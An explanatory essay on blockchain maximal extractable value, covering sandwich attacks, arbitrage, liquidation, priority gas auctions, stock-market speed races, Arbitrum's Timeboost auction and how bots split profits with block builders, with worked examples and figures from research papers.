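# What blockchain MEV teaches about designing rules that automated exploiters will attack

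## What is maximal extractable value, and what kind of experiment is it?

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from including, excluding, inserting or reordering transactions in a blockchain block, beyond the ordinary fees and rewards. Bots have competed for it since the late 2010s, mostly on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as payments. They work around the clock, under published rules and for real money. Their competition has left an unusually long and detailed record of what happens when automated systems probe rules, which can help people who write rules for markets, auctions or AI training.

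### Blocks, queues and rules

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, without a central bookkeeper. They add entries in batches called blocks, and Ethereum can add a new block every 12 seconds. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger. It can hold assets and move them according to its code when someone sends it a transaction. Exchanges and lenders on Ethereum are smart contracts.

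A transaction takes effect only when it is included in a block. The sender usually broadcasts it to the network, where it waits in the mempool, a public waiting area that anyone can read. The sender pays a fee for the computation and can add a priority fee, a tip to whoever makes the block. The proposer is the validator (until September 2022, the miner) whose turn it is to add the next block. Most proposers now use blocks assembled by builders, specialists who bid to have their blocks chosen. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of such blocks at over 92.5% in December 2025. Builders take bundles of transactions from searchers, the people and firms whose bots look for MEV.

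Whoever decides the sequence in which transactions take effect is the ordering controller, and that discretion is where MEV comes from. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the definition in symbols. For a ledger in state s₀ and a set A of pending transactions,

MEV(s₀, A) = max over σ in Σ(A) of profit(s₀, σ),

where Σ(A) contains every ordering of every subset of A. For the formula to cover inserted trades, A has to contain the controller's own transactions too. This is potential MEV, the most that a perfect searcher could take. Realized MEV, the amount that bots do take, is smaller, because rivals get in the way, attempts fail and transactions cost money.

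Two ideas from economics help in judging such a system. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions (bids, orders, votes) into outcomes and payments. It is incentive compatible if each participant does best by acting as the designer intended, typically by stating their wishes honestly. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding below your true value can only make you miss something you would gladly have bought at the price, and bidding above it can only make you pay more than the item is worth to you. Bidding your true value is therefore the best strategy, whatever the others do. But the proof covers only the actions in the model, so it doesn't cover an auctioneer who reads the bids and adds a false one just under the highest to raise the price.

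Whoever controls the order of transactions on Ethereum is in roughly that auctioneer's position. The term MEV comes from *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), where the M stood for "miner". The paper argued that researchers had created serious blind spots by studying smart contracts apart from the machinery that orders transactions.

### Arbitrage, liquidation and the sandwich

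Much of the trading on Ethereum goes through automated market makers (AMMs). An AMM is a contract that holds two assets and uses a formula to set the price between them. In the most common design, the product of the two holdings must stay constant, so the more of one asset a trader buys, the more expensive it becomes.

Suppose a pool charges no fee and holds 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and 2,000,000 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar). The product of the two balances is 2 billion, and the price is 2,000 USDC per ETH, the same as everywhere else. A user spends 100,000 USDC on ETH, which raises the pool's balance to 2,100,000 USDC. To keep the product unchanged, the pool must hold 2,000,000,000 / 2,100,000 = 952.38 ETH, so the user receives the other 47.62 ETH at an average price of 2,100 USDC. The pool's price for the next small trade is now 2,205 USDC.

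*Arbitrage* closes the gap. A bot buys 47.62 ETH elsewhere for 95,238 USDC, sells them to the pool for 100,000 and keeps 4,762. The sale returns the pool to where it began. An AMM of this kind can follow the outside price only through arbitrage, which is why *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, 2026) calls it the only benign form among the common ones. If both trades take place on the ledger, the bot can combine them in a single transaction that is reversed if either one fails. If one takes place on a centralized exchange, a company that keeps its own books, the bot's owner carries the risk that the price moves between the trades.

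In a *liquidation*, someone repays part of a borrower's debt and takes collateral at a discount. Lending contracts require borrowers to lock up collateral worth more than the debt, often 150% of it, and anyone may liquidate the loan when the collateral's value falls below the threshold. With a 5% discount, a bot that repays 5,000 USDC receives assets worth about 5,263 USDC. Lenders need this done promptly, and the profit goes to the bot whose transaction comes directly after the price change.

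The *sandwich* is a pair of trades placed just before and just after someone else's trade, to profit from the price move that it causes. It feeds on a safety setting. Since the pool's price may shift while a transaction waits, the user states the least that they will accept, and the trade fails if the pool would pay out less. Let the user above accept 2% less than the quoted 47.62 ETH, so that the minimum is 46.67. That figure is legible in the mempool, and a bot can calculate from it the largest purchase that it can put in front without making the user's trade fail. If the bot spends b USDC first, the user receives

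2,000,000,000 × 100,000 / ((2,000,000 + b) × (2,100,000 + b)) ETH,

and this equals 46.67 when b is about 20,800. The three trades then run as follows.

| Trade | Paid in | Taken out | ETH in pool | USDC in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1,000.00 | 2,000,000 |
| Bot buys | 20,800 USDC | 10.29 ETH | 989.71 | 2,020,800 |
| User buys | 100,000 USDC | 46.67 ETH | 943.04 | 2,120,800 |
| Bot sells | 10.29 ETH | 22,898 USDC | 953.33 | 2,097,902 |

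The bot has put in 20,800 USDC and taken out 22,898, a gain of about 2,100. That gain comes from the user, who paid 100,000 USDC for 46.67 ETH that an undisturbed pool would have sold for 97,902.

At the outside price of 2,000 USDC, the user's ETH is worth 6,667 USDC less than they paid for it. Without the bot, the shortfall would have been 4,762 USDC, the cost of making a large trade in a shallow pool. The sandwich adds the other 1,905. It also takes 193 from the arbitrageur who trades afterwards, because it leaves the pool's price slightly closer to the outside price. On a real exchange, the pool's fees and the price of a place in the block would reduce the bot's profit of about 2,100.

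Users submit the worst price they would accept, and the exchange publishes it to people who can act on it. The user in the example receives almost exactly that price. A tighter limit would have protected them better, but it would also have raised the risk of the trade failing because of an ordinary price movement.

### How thoroughly the bots search

*Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) points to two properties of Ethereum that make it easy to search for profitable attacks: a transaction either completes in full or changes nothing, and the state of the ledger determines its result. A bot can therefore simulate an attack in advance to learn what it would earn. The bot also doesn't need to understand what it is attacking, as an incident in August 2020 showed.

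In *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, published by their employer, the investment firm Paradigm, Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020) describe an attempt to rescue about $12,000. Someone had mistakenly sent tokens representing a share in a pool on Uniswap, a large AMM exchange, to the pool's own contract. Robinson realised that anyone who called the contract's "burn" function could collect the money, which had sat there unnoticed for about eight hours. Attempting the rescue was risky because some bots copy any profitable transaction they find in the mempool, replace the sender's address with their own and pay to go first.

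He and several engineers therefore tried to disguise the call. They wrote one contract that would collect the money only after another had switched it on, and they planned to send both transactions in time for the same block. A bot that tested the collecting transaction by itself would see it fail. But the service that connected them to the network kept rejecting that transaction because it looked bound to fail. After several attempts, and under time pressure, they let the collecting transaction go into a later block than the one that switched the contract on. Within seconds of it reaching the mempool, someone made the same call and took the funds.

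The lost rescue was a single case, but Qin and colleagues tested the technique more broadly. They wrote their own copying algorithm, ran it over 32 months of past transactions, and found that it could have earned about $35 million.

The other case concerns the size of the prey. On 30 April 2026 Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, sold 26,544 units of a minor token called DigitalBits and received 0.00197 ETH, less than $5. According to Protos' *JaredFromSubway.eth sandwich attacked Vitalik Buterin*, he had set his minimum to zero, so he would have accepted any price at all. A bot known as jaredfromsubway.eth sold the same token just before him, which pushed the price down, and bought it back just after him. This is the worked example in mirror image, with the limit removed. (In the fee-free pool above, a buyer with no minimum could lose nearly the whole 100,000 USDC to a bot with enough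 capital.)

CoinDesk reported that the bot put up $1.14 million to make about $4 before fees, and CoinTurk, relaying CoinDesk's analysis, adds that it lost money after fees. The accounts don't fully agree. CoinTurk says the bot pushed the token's price up, which would have helped a seller; perhaps the bot bought tokens in one pool to sell them in another. Nobody has explained why its operator accepted a losing trade. Most likely, nobody reviewed the trade and the software attacks any trade that fits its pattern.

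In August 2014, a year before Ethereum's launch, a trader using the pseudonym pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners could carry out this attack, and Buterin replied to the post.

### How much money is at stake

There is no reliable total for MEV. The best measured part is arbitrage between centralized exchanges and those on the ledger. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) identified 7.2 million such trades on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025. It estimated that 19 large searchers extracted $233.8 million with them before payments to builders, or about $148 million a year. Cointelegraph puts traders' losses to sandwich attacks at about $60 million in the year to October 2025. Together these figures suggest a total above $200 million a year on Ethereum, though the periods differ and a victim's loss is not quite the same as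 an attacker's revenue.

The larger figure rests on a guess about when each searcher closed the position elsewhere, because the ledger records only one half of each arbitrage. Wu and colleagues assumed this happened at the moment when that searcher's trades would have earned the most on average, which could overstate the revenue. Their filter for recognising the trades probably misses some, which would understate it. In one large Uniswap pool that Ladóczki and colleagues studied over 17 days in September 2025, a similar filter found about $2 million of such arbitrage volume a day, while their model of how often prices diverge implied about $3.7 million. Sandwiches accounted for about $90,000 of the pool's daily volume but were far more lucrative per dollar traded, yielding about $414 of MEV a day, compared with the model's estimate of $1,454 for arbitrage with outside exchanges.

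Statistics on sandwich attacks also have problems. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* analyzed data from March 2026 and examined a public EigenPhi dashboard that showed $4.75 million of sandwich profits in 30 days. Three attacks made up 99% of that total. In one of them, the victim had swapped $1.44, but an error in handling a nearly worthless token with a 90% trading fee led the dashboard to record a profit of $1.79 million. Without the three attacks, the average profit per attack fell from about $76 to under $1. EigenPhi also supplied Cointelegraph's data, so the $60 million figure deserves some caution. Reported numbers of attacks differ too. Cointelegraph describes a data set of more than 95,000 for the year, while CoinDesk gives 60,000 to 90,000 a month.

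The $200 million also excludes liquidations, arbitrage done entirely on the ledger, smaller searchers and every other blockchain. The amount from other blockchains may be large. Blockworks' *MEV collected by validators is now higher on Solana than on Ethereum* reported that validators on Solana, a rival chain, had collected just under $7 million in MEV in one week.

### A natural experiment with gaps

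Economists speak of a natural experiment when circumstances, not a researcher, set up the conditions for a test. As an experiment of this kind, MEV has several advantages. The rules are public, down to the code of the contracts. The ledger records every executed trade with its price, fee and position in the block, so other people can check a finding years later. The stakes are real, and settled transactions are final. Entry is open, at least in principle. Qin and colleagues found profits spread over 11,289 addresses in the 32 months to August 2021. The bots also mostly follow the rules. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, notes that front-running and sandwiching succeed without violating the protocol, which makes them a test of the rules themselves and not of their enforcement.

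As an experiment, MEV lacks a control group. Ethereum has run under one set of rules at a time, and there is no copy of it where the same users traded without bots. Other chains are poor substitutes because their users, fees and bots all differ at once, so a comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one rule. Rollups, for example, are cheaper networks that settle their records on Ethereum. They have no public mempool, and *There Will Be Spam* (2026) finds that searchers on them send speculative transactions that look for a profit only once they are running. MEV is therefore better evidence about whether bots will find a given weakness than about how much harm a different rule would have prevented. It is also weaker evidence about who gained, since profits on centralized exchanges leave no public trace.

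The rules also changed while the experiment ran. At first, bots bid openly against one another for a place in the block. Later they could use approved private channels, and in 2022 validators replaced miners. Nearly a third of the sandwiches that Qin and colleagues counted up to August 2021 had already bypassed the mempool. Users have adapted too. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* reports that 95% of trading volume on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges now goes through private channels. The rest is publicly visible and probably comes from careless users. TodayOnChain, summarising Cointelegraph's study, says monthly sandwich extraction fell from nearly $10 million to about $2.5 million between November 2024 and October 2025. The drop may reflect better defences, fewer visible victims, or a few mispriced tokens that raised the early figures.

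## What did the speed race in stock trading show before blockchains?

Before Ethereum existed, bots on stock exchanges were already competing on speed to get their instructions processed first. Economists have studied that contest using good data on the losers, which MEV records often lack. Their work explains how a queue that looks fair can set off a costly race. Arbitrum, a large rollup, later ran into the same problem and tried to solve it with an auction.

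### How an order book rewards the fastest message

Most stock exchanges run a continuous limit order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price or better, and the book lists the offers that nobody has accepted yet. The exchange processes incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell and make money from the difference between the two prices, called the spread.

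Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $100.01, and news then raises the value of a share to $100.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its stale offer, while other firms that have seen the same news send orders to buy. The exchange has to process one message first. If that message is an order to buy, the buyer gains 9 cents a share, or $90, at the market maker's expense. The buyers outnumber the market maker, so one of them will probably be first. If the market maker is one of ten equally fast firms in the race, its cancellation comes first only one time in ten.

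Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, looked for such openings between two assets that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund whose shares trade on exchanges near New York. Their prices move almost in lockstep over an hour but hardly move together over a thousandth of a second, because one price changes first and the other takes a moment to follow. In that moment a trader can buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one at almost no risk. In exchange records from 2005 to 2011, the median duration of an opening fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. The number of openings rose and fell with market turbulence. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated the total profit available from this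 pair alone at about $75 million a year.

Competition ordinarily reduces profits because a rival can offer a better price. But a stale offer sells at its posted price to whoever arrives first, so a rival can only try to arrive sooner. Faster reactions don't shrink the price gap, because its size depends on how far the first price jumps. Firms therefore spent money on speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a privately built $300 million cable project from 2010 that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from about 16 milliseconds to 13.

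Budish and colleagues also built a model that shows who pays. Let s be the spread, so that a market maker earns s/2 from each ordinary investor, and let λ be the rate at which investors arrive. Let L be the expected loss on stale offers per unit of time if the market maker never cancels in time. With N equally fast firms, one of them making the market, the expected earnings are

market maker: λ × s/2 − L × (N − 1)/N

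each of the others: L/N.

Any firm may take either role, so the two must be equally profitable, which gives λ × s/2 = L. What investors pay through the spread therefore equals the prize in the race. If speed costs each firm c, new firms join until L/N = c. Then N × c = L, so the racers together spend the whole prize on speed. Because c doesn't appear in the first equation, cheaper technology brings in more racers but doesn't change the spread.

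The model assumes that all news is public and that investors never know more than the market maker, so it isolates one cost of trading and leaves out others. Romero reports that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. That is compatible with the model, because automation may have made trading cheaper overall while the race kept it more expensive than it needed to be. The argument depends only on a rule that serves the first message first, so it would also apply to AI agents that favour the fastest offer.

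### Counting the races

The futures study inferred races from price gaps. Observing races directly is harder because ordinary market data omit failed attempts. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing the winner of a race but not the losers.

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) analyzed the complete message traffic of the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two firms sent messages about the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book, so close together that neither could have been reacting to the other, and at least one message succeeded and at least one failed. For a stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies, this happened about once a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds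 (millionths of a second) and accounted for about 20% of trading volume.

The average race was worth only about half a price tick, the smallest possible price change. Six firms accounted for over 80% of all wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races act as a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or $5 on a trade of $100,000, and that a design without them would cut the cost of liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) by 17%. They also estimated that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated that figure from nine weeks of data on one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London counts. The tax is too small for most individual investors to notice, which helps explain why they have not pressed for reform.

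### Batches and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing the queue with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at the single price at which supply meets demand. In the example above, several firms would try to buy the stale offer within the same interval. A firm that bid $100.01 would lose to one that bid $100.05, so the bids would rise towards $100.10. Even if the market maker failed to cancel, it would sell at close to the true value.

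A small speed advantage still helps when news breaks just before the interval closes. For a firm 0.1 milliseconds faster than the market maker, that means the last thousandth of a 100-millisecond interval. If two such firms see the news, they have to bid against each other. In a letter to the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish, Cramton and Shim also claimed that trading firms would have no reason to sacrifice the reliability of their code for speed, that regulators would have a clearer record of events, and that deeper markets would be less prone to sudden brief crashes.

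The objections to batch auctions are mostly about the transition. A trader who buys on one exchange and hedges on another wants to know at once whether the first trade went through, but has to wait for the batch. Bots can race between exchanges if their batches run at different times or if some exchanges keep continuous trading. An exchange that switches alone may lose customers who want immediate execution. Exchanges also earn money from the race by selling fast data feeds and space for computers beside their own. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long matched orders in periodic auctions, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

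Some exchanges have added periodic auctions alongside the continuous book, and others have adopted speed bumps, which are short deliberate delays. IEX, a US exchange that regulators approved in 2016, holds incoming messages for 350 microseconds. This protects orders whose price IEX adjusts to follow the wider market, because IEX can update them while a bot's message is still waiting. It doesn't change who wins a race between two incoming messages, since both wait equally long. Another version delays only orders that would trade against an existing offer and lets cancellations through immediately. This helps market makers, but it also lets them advertise prices that they can withdraw when someone tries to accept. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected a four-millisecond delay of this kind on Cboe's EDGA exchange, because Cboe had not shown that the delay was fair to traders.

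### The race returns on Arbitrum

Until April 2025, Arbitrum's sequencer, the single operator that sets transaction order, processed transactions strictly in order of arrival. Arbitrum has no public mempool, so bots can't sandwich pending trades, but they can still race to arbitrage an AMM against centralized exchanges. An AMM is like a market maker that never cancels its stale offers.

Low fees also let bots send many copies of a transaction in the hope that one arrives at the right moment. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) credits Umbra Research with first documenting this on Solana. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) found speculative probing prominent on all three rollups it examined (Arbitrum, Base and Optimism) and largely negligible on Ethereum itself. First-come ordering can't be the only cause, since Capponi and Zhu's *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025)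 cites evidence that bots often send duplicates rather than pay higher fees even on networks that rank transactions by fee.

Arbitrum's answer, Timeboost, started on 17 April 2025. It sells a 200-millisecond head start for one minute at a time. Bidders submit sealed bids during the first 45 seconds of the preceding minute, leaving 15 seconds to settle the auction on the ledger. The winner pays the second-highest bid, or a reserve price of 0.001 ETH if no other bid reaches it. During the winner's minute, the sequencer executes the winner's transactions on arrival and holds everyone else's for 200 milliseconds, so Timeboost works as a speed bump that the winner has paid to skip.

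*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) covers 494,608 of these auctions up to 13 April 2026. They raised 2,442.84 ETH, about $7.1 million or $14 a minute, for the Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the network. Three of the 32 winners took 99.74% of the rounds. They were the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, and Kairos, a service that resells access to the fast lane one transaction at a time. On average, the winner used the lane in only 10.72% of the blocks in its minute.

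Bidders in the auction also have to price something they can't see yet. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) estimates what Wintermute and Selini earned in the fast lane in August 2025. The two firms paid $579,000 for their rounds. Their trades brought in about $1.07 million, or $2.14 million if losing trades are left out on the assumption that they served other purposes. Arbitrum therefore captured between 27% and 54% of the value. The bids tracked the profit of a particular minute poorly but followed longer trends much better, which suggests that bidders could tell a turbulent hour from a quiet one but couldn't predict which minute would be profitable.

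In February 2026 the two firms largely stopped bidding and began buying access through Kairos instead. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tracked what followed.

| Period in 2026 | Reserve price (ETH) | Rounds with a bid | Rounds won by Kairos | Median price paid, as share of top bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 | 17,065 | 1.4% | 62.7% |
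| 12–18 February | 0.001 | 8,593 | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 | 194 | 23.7% | too few bids |
| 25 February–12 March | 0.001 | 21,837 | 78.4% | 14.8% |

In a second-price auction, the seller's income depends on a serious second bidder, even though honest bidding may be the best strategy. For six days Kairos mostly bid a flat 0.004 ETH and usually paid little more than the reserve. On 17 February an unidentified bidder, whose address begins with the digits of pi, started bidding just below 0.004 ETH. It won 13 rounds and set the price in 1,238, so its main effect was to make Kairos pay more. Arbitrum then raised the reserve price more than sevenfold, and bidding almost stopped until Arbitrum reversed the change a week later.

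The two firms' estimated trading profits stayed broadly similar throughout, which fits a shift of money away from Arbitrum better than a more efficient use of the lane. *Just-in-Time Resale* does not allege an agreement, since the firms may simply have found the reseller more convenient. It is unclear who kept the difference. Kairos paid about $151,000 in auctions during the study and visibly received about $8,000, so the two firms probably made other payments to Kairos off the ledger. One remedy the paper tests is a reserve price that rises with the variance of recent prices. On bids from August 2025 to January 2026, it would have raised at least 80% of the sum of the top bids. That test assumes that bidders would have bid the same under the new rule, which their response to the February increase gives reason to doubt.

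The evidence on whether Timeboost reduced spam is mixed. *Just-in-Time Resale* reports that Capponi and Zhu, who look for bursts of near-identical transactions, found that spam fell after Timeboost began. Messias and Ferreira Torres count failed transactions, which fell from 13.83% of all Arbitrum traffic before the launch to 12.61% after it. But 30.49% of the transactions in the fast lane failed. When Messias and Ferreira Torres replayed six that Kairos had submitted for one block, each succeeded alone, although four had failed when run in sequence. Those four had paid Kairos nothing, so its customers could make attempts for free. The fall in the overall failure rate is weak evidence that the auction reduced spam, because it is small and other things changed on Arbitrum during the year. The fast-lane failures are better evidence that traders who share a paid head start still race each other.

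On Ethereum, by contrast, position is mostly for sale. Builders can raise their bids for a block until just before the proposer chooses. They are pricing trades they have already assembled, whereas a Timeboost bidder has to guess what trading opportunities will arise in the next minute. Speed still matters at the end of the bidding, because a builder with the latest prices can value the block more accurately than one whose prices are a moment old.

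## Who keeps the profit when bots compete?

A searcher who finds a profitable trade still needs the block position that makes it work, and rivals may compete for that position to make the same trade. How much profit the winner keeps depends on who else has found the trade, whether they agree on its value, and how much it costs to lose.

### Bidding for a prize that everyone can see

Suppose two bots find an arbitrage worth $1,000 to whichever trades first. Executing the trade costs bot A $10 and bot B $15. Whoever controls transaction order gives the first position to the highest bidder and charges the loser nothing.

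1. B gains from any winning bid below $985, and A gains from any winning bid below $990.
2. If B offers $500, A does better to offer $501 and keep $489 than to give up. B then has the same reason to offer $502, and so on.
3. B drops out at $985. A wins with a few cents more and keeps about $5.

The ordering controller receives V minus the runner-up's costs, which is 98.5% of the prize. The winner, A, keeps only the difference between the two bots' costs. If V were $1 million and the costs stayed the same, A would still keep $5. A third bot with costs of $12 would cut A's profit to $2, while one with costs of $20 would not affect it. Sealed bids lead to the same result if the bots know each other's costs, because B would beat any bid from A below $985.

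The argument breaks down if a rival may not have found the trade. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) models searchers who each discover an opportunity only with some probability. In a small example that ignores costs, two equally good bots each find the $1,000 trade 90% of the time and submit sealed bids without knowing whether the other is present. A bot that finds the trade can bid almost nothing and still win when it is alone, which earns it $100 on average. In equilibrium it earns exactly that, and the seller receives $810 on average. If each bot finds the trade only half the time, the seller's average falls to $250. In both cases the seller's average is the full prize multiplied by the chance that both bots found it.

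A market can have many bots but little competition for a particular trade. Sarenche and Liu cite earlier research that found validators receive most of the value when many searchers find similar opportunities, while searchers keep more when few do.

### The bidding wars on early Ethereum

To study how bots competed when this market was young, Daian and colleagues spent nine months logging 708 million observations of suspected arbitrage bots from six modified Ethereum nodes around the world. They measured profits on the simplest trades, in which a single transaction buys and sells on one or more exchanges and comes out ahead in every asset it trades. By early 2019 bots had collected more than $6 million from such trades. The true total was higher, because the count covered only a few exchanges.

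A bot bid through its transaction fee, which is the gas used (a measure of computation) multiplied by a price per unit of gas. To raise its bid, the bot sent the same transaction again at a higher gas price, which replaced the old version. Miners had an incentive to put the transaction with the highest gas price first. Daian and colleagues called this contest a priority gas auction. It ended at a random moment, when a miner found the next block. The loser paid too, because its transaction usually entered the block, failed, and still owed a fee for the gas it had used.

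On 15 November 2018 someone offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, apparently by mistake. Buying tokens at the normal price and selling them to this person would earn 0.79 ETH, or $267. Two bots competed for the trade, placing 85 bids in under 14 seconds. In the first five seconds their bids rose from 25 to 134 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of gas, and then a miner's block ended the auction. The winner paid $5.13 and the loser about $1.50, so the miner received about 2.5% of the $267.

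Both bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, presumably because they had not yet received the block. If the losing bot's trade needed as much gas as the winner's, its last bid would have cost 1.00 ETH for a prize of 0.79 ETH. The bid still made sense because winning at that price would have lost the bot 0.21 ETH overall, while stopping at its previous price would have cost it 0.26 ETH for a failed transaction. So a rule that charges losers can push bids above the value of the prize.

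Daian and colleagues studied three bidding strategies. In *blind raising*, a bot raises its bid on a fixed schedule, whatever its rival does. In *reactive counterbidding*, it waits for a higher bid and beats it by the smallest permitted amount. Blind raising can win if the other bot sees new bids too late and keeps responding to an old price. In the *cooperative* strategy, two bots take turns making the smallest raise the network software allows, 12.5% above their own previous bid. If one bids too early or too high, the other immediately raises its bid until no profit is left. With delays like those on Ethereum, neither bot gains by deviating, since a block may arrive at any moment and each has a chance of winning with a low bid.

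Over time the bots' typical raises converged on 12.5% and 15%. This is consistent with tacit cooperation, but a bot designed only to avoid overpaying might have made the same raises.

Across 138,948 trades, the winning bots kept a median of 65% of the revenue. In many contested trades the winner kept almost nothing, although on average the winners still kept most of the revenue. The calculation leaves out the cost of failed transactions, so the bots really kept somewhat less. They still kept far more than bot A's 0.5%, because most trades had only one bidder and the random ending often stopped a contest before the price had risen far.

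Profits also attracted new competitors. In August 2017, Daian and colleagues published an early account of these trades and estimated that a bot could earn about $2,500 a day from them. Their own bot captured 58% of the opportunities it tried for, but others soon outcompeted it. Most of the profitable bots they later tracked started shortly after the publication.

*Flash Boys 2.0* also predicted that sealed bids would become normal once validators replaced miners, because the timing of blocks would be predictable. If losing is free, each bot should bid nearly all of the profit. Ethereum now works roughly this way. Searchers send their bids privately to builders, who, as *Blockspace Under Pressure* explains, filter out most losing bids before they reach the ledger.

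### When the value is partly private

Arbitrage between centralized exchanges and the ledger tests this prediction, because Wu and colleagues estimated both what searchers earned and what they paid to builders. The 19 searchers in their study paid builders about 61% of their combined revenue. The share varies widely between searchers, as this selection shows. All the names except SCP and Wintermute are labels that Wu and colleagues gave to anonymous searchers.

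| Searcher | Relationship with builders | Estimated revenue | Share paid to builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCP | Integrated with beaverbuild | $71.1 million | 81% |
| Wintermute | Integrated with rsync | $71.4 million | 66% |
| Kayle | Sends 52% of its volume to Titan | $28.3 million | 57% |
| Shen | Neutral | $18.1 million | 35% |
| Lucian | Neutral | $10.9 million | 36% |
| Maokai | Neutral | $4.4 million | 25% |
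| Karma | Neutral | $3.0 million | 17% |

SCP and Wintermute paid nearly 90% of their revenue to their own builders when those builders made the block, so much of the money stayed within the same business. These high payments therefore do not show that competition took the searchers' profit. In the blocks that SCP's builder, beaverbuild, won, it kept $66.7 million, while SCP made $11.1 million as a searcher. When the share of blocks made by Wintermute's builder, rsync, fell below 5% in September 2024, Wintermute's profit margin rebounded, which suggests that it had been paying extra to support rsync.

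The neutral searchers, who spread their trades over several builders, better show how much profit competition removes. Their median profit margins were mostly between 30% and 70%. They could keep this much because their rivals did not know exactly what a trade was worth. A searcher who buys a token on the ledger must sell it on an outside exchange, and the proceeds depend on the price there a moment later, the exchange's fees, the size of the sale and the tokens the searcher already holds.

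Suppose bot A expects to make $1,000 after its other costs, while B expects only $700 because it has a slower price feed and pays higher exchange fees. B stops bidding at $700, so A wins for slightly more and keeps nearly $300, which is again the gap between the winner and the runner-up. Uncertainty about the outside price lowers bids further. The bot that most overestimates that price is the most likely to win, so each bot has to bid below its own estimate of the profit to avoid losing money. Economists call this danger the winner's curse. It hardly affected the trades that Daian and colleagues measured, because those trades either made their profit in one transaction or reversed.

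Wu and colleagues found signs of these differences. The typical return on SCP's trades was highest if it sold half a second after the block's scheduled time, compared with one second for Lucian and Maokai and one and a half for Wintermute. The largest searchers mostly traded heavily used tokens in big amounts, and nearly 90% of trades by searchers of this type earned less than 0.2% of the amount traded. Smaller searchers who specialized in less popular tokens made smaller trades, but half of those trades earned more than 0.4%. Four searchers appeared to hold what they bought instead of selling at once.

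The estimates probably overstate these specialists' margins. Wu and colleagues ignored the effect of a searcher's own sale on the outside price, which is greatest for tokens that few people trade. The margin also has to cover capital, fast connections and the risk of holding tokens. Searchers tied to builders could have earned more than the table implies if the builders gave them unseen rebates. The gap between tied and neutral searchers is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates contained a good deal of error, but "30% to 70%" is an upper bound on neutral searchers' profit.

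Uncertainty about the coming minute likewise helped bidders for Arbitrum's fast lane keep much of its value. By contrast, any bot can calculate a sandwich from the mempool. The tiny average profit from sandwiches fits the bidding argument, but it may instead reflect the small size of most victims' trades. The average also doesn't show what share of the revenue the bots paid away.

### Spending the prize on attempts

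Searchers pay a fee for every speculative transaction their bots send on a rollup, whether or not it finds an opportunity. Ethereum has bundling services that include a searcher's transactions only if they succeed, so failed attempts cost nothing, but rollups generally lack such services.

*Blockspace Under Pressure* works out how many attempts the bots will make. Suppose a trade worth r appears at a random place in a block among S identical attempts, and the next attempt after it takes the profit. The trade has S + 1 possible places in the order, and only in the last place does no attempt follow it. The attempts therefore win it with probability S/(S + 1), and each one expects to earn r/(S + 1). If an attempt costs c, bots add more until

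r/(S + 1) = c, so S = r/c − 1.

With a $100 prize and a $0.05 fee, the formula gives 1,999 attempts. Together they cost $99.95 and collect $99.95 on average, so the bots as a group earn nothing. The formula treats the attempts as equal, but a searcher with better equipment may still make a profit.

The network's operator controls the ordering and collects the fees here too, but it has to run 1,999 attempts, and everyone who keeps a full copy of the ledger has to store them. An auction would need only one transaction. If each attempt costs the network about five cents to process, that expense uses up the whole prize. Stock traders similarly spent the value of stale offers on faster cables.

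Bots on fast chains appear to have paid much less in fees than their share of the load on the network. Mancino and Sevim, summarizing *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, report that speculative bots used more than 50% of the gas on Base and Optimism in early 2025 but paid less than 25% of the fees. Only 6% to 12% of the bots' attempts led to a trade.

*There Will Be Spam* uses a broader definition of spam: any transaction that could be removed without changing anything on the ledger except the fees paid. Between September 2023 and July 2025, spam made up 2.6% of transactions on Ethereum, 24% on Optimism and 37% on Base. Speculative MEV accounted for 57% of the spam on Optimism and 68% on Base. The rest included ordinary trades that failed and phishing attempts.

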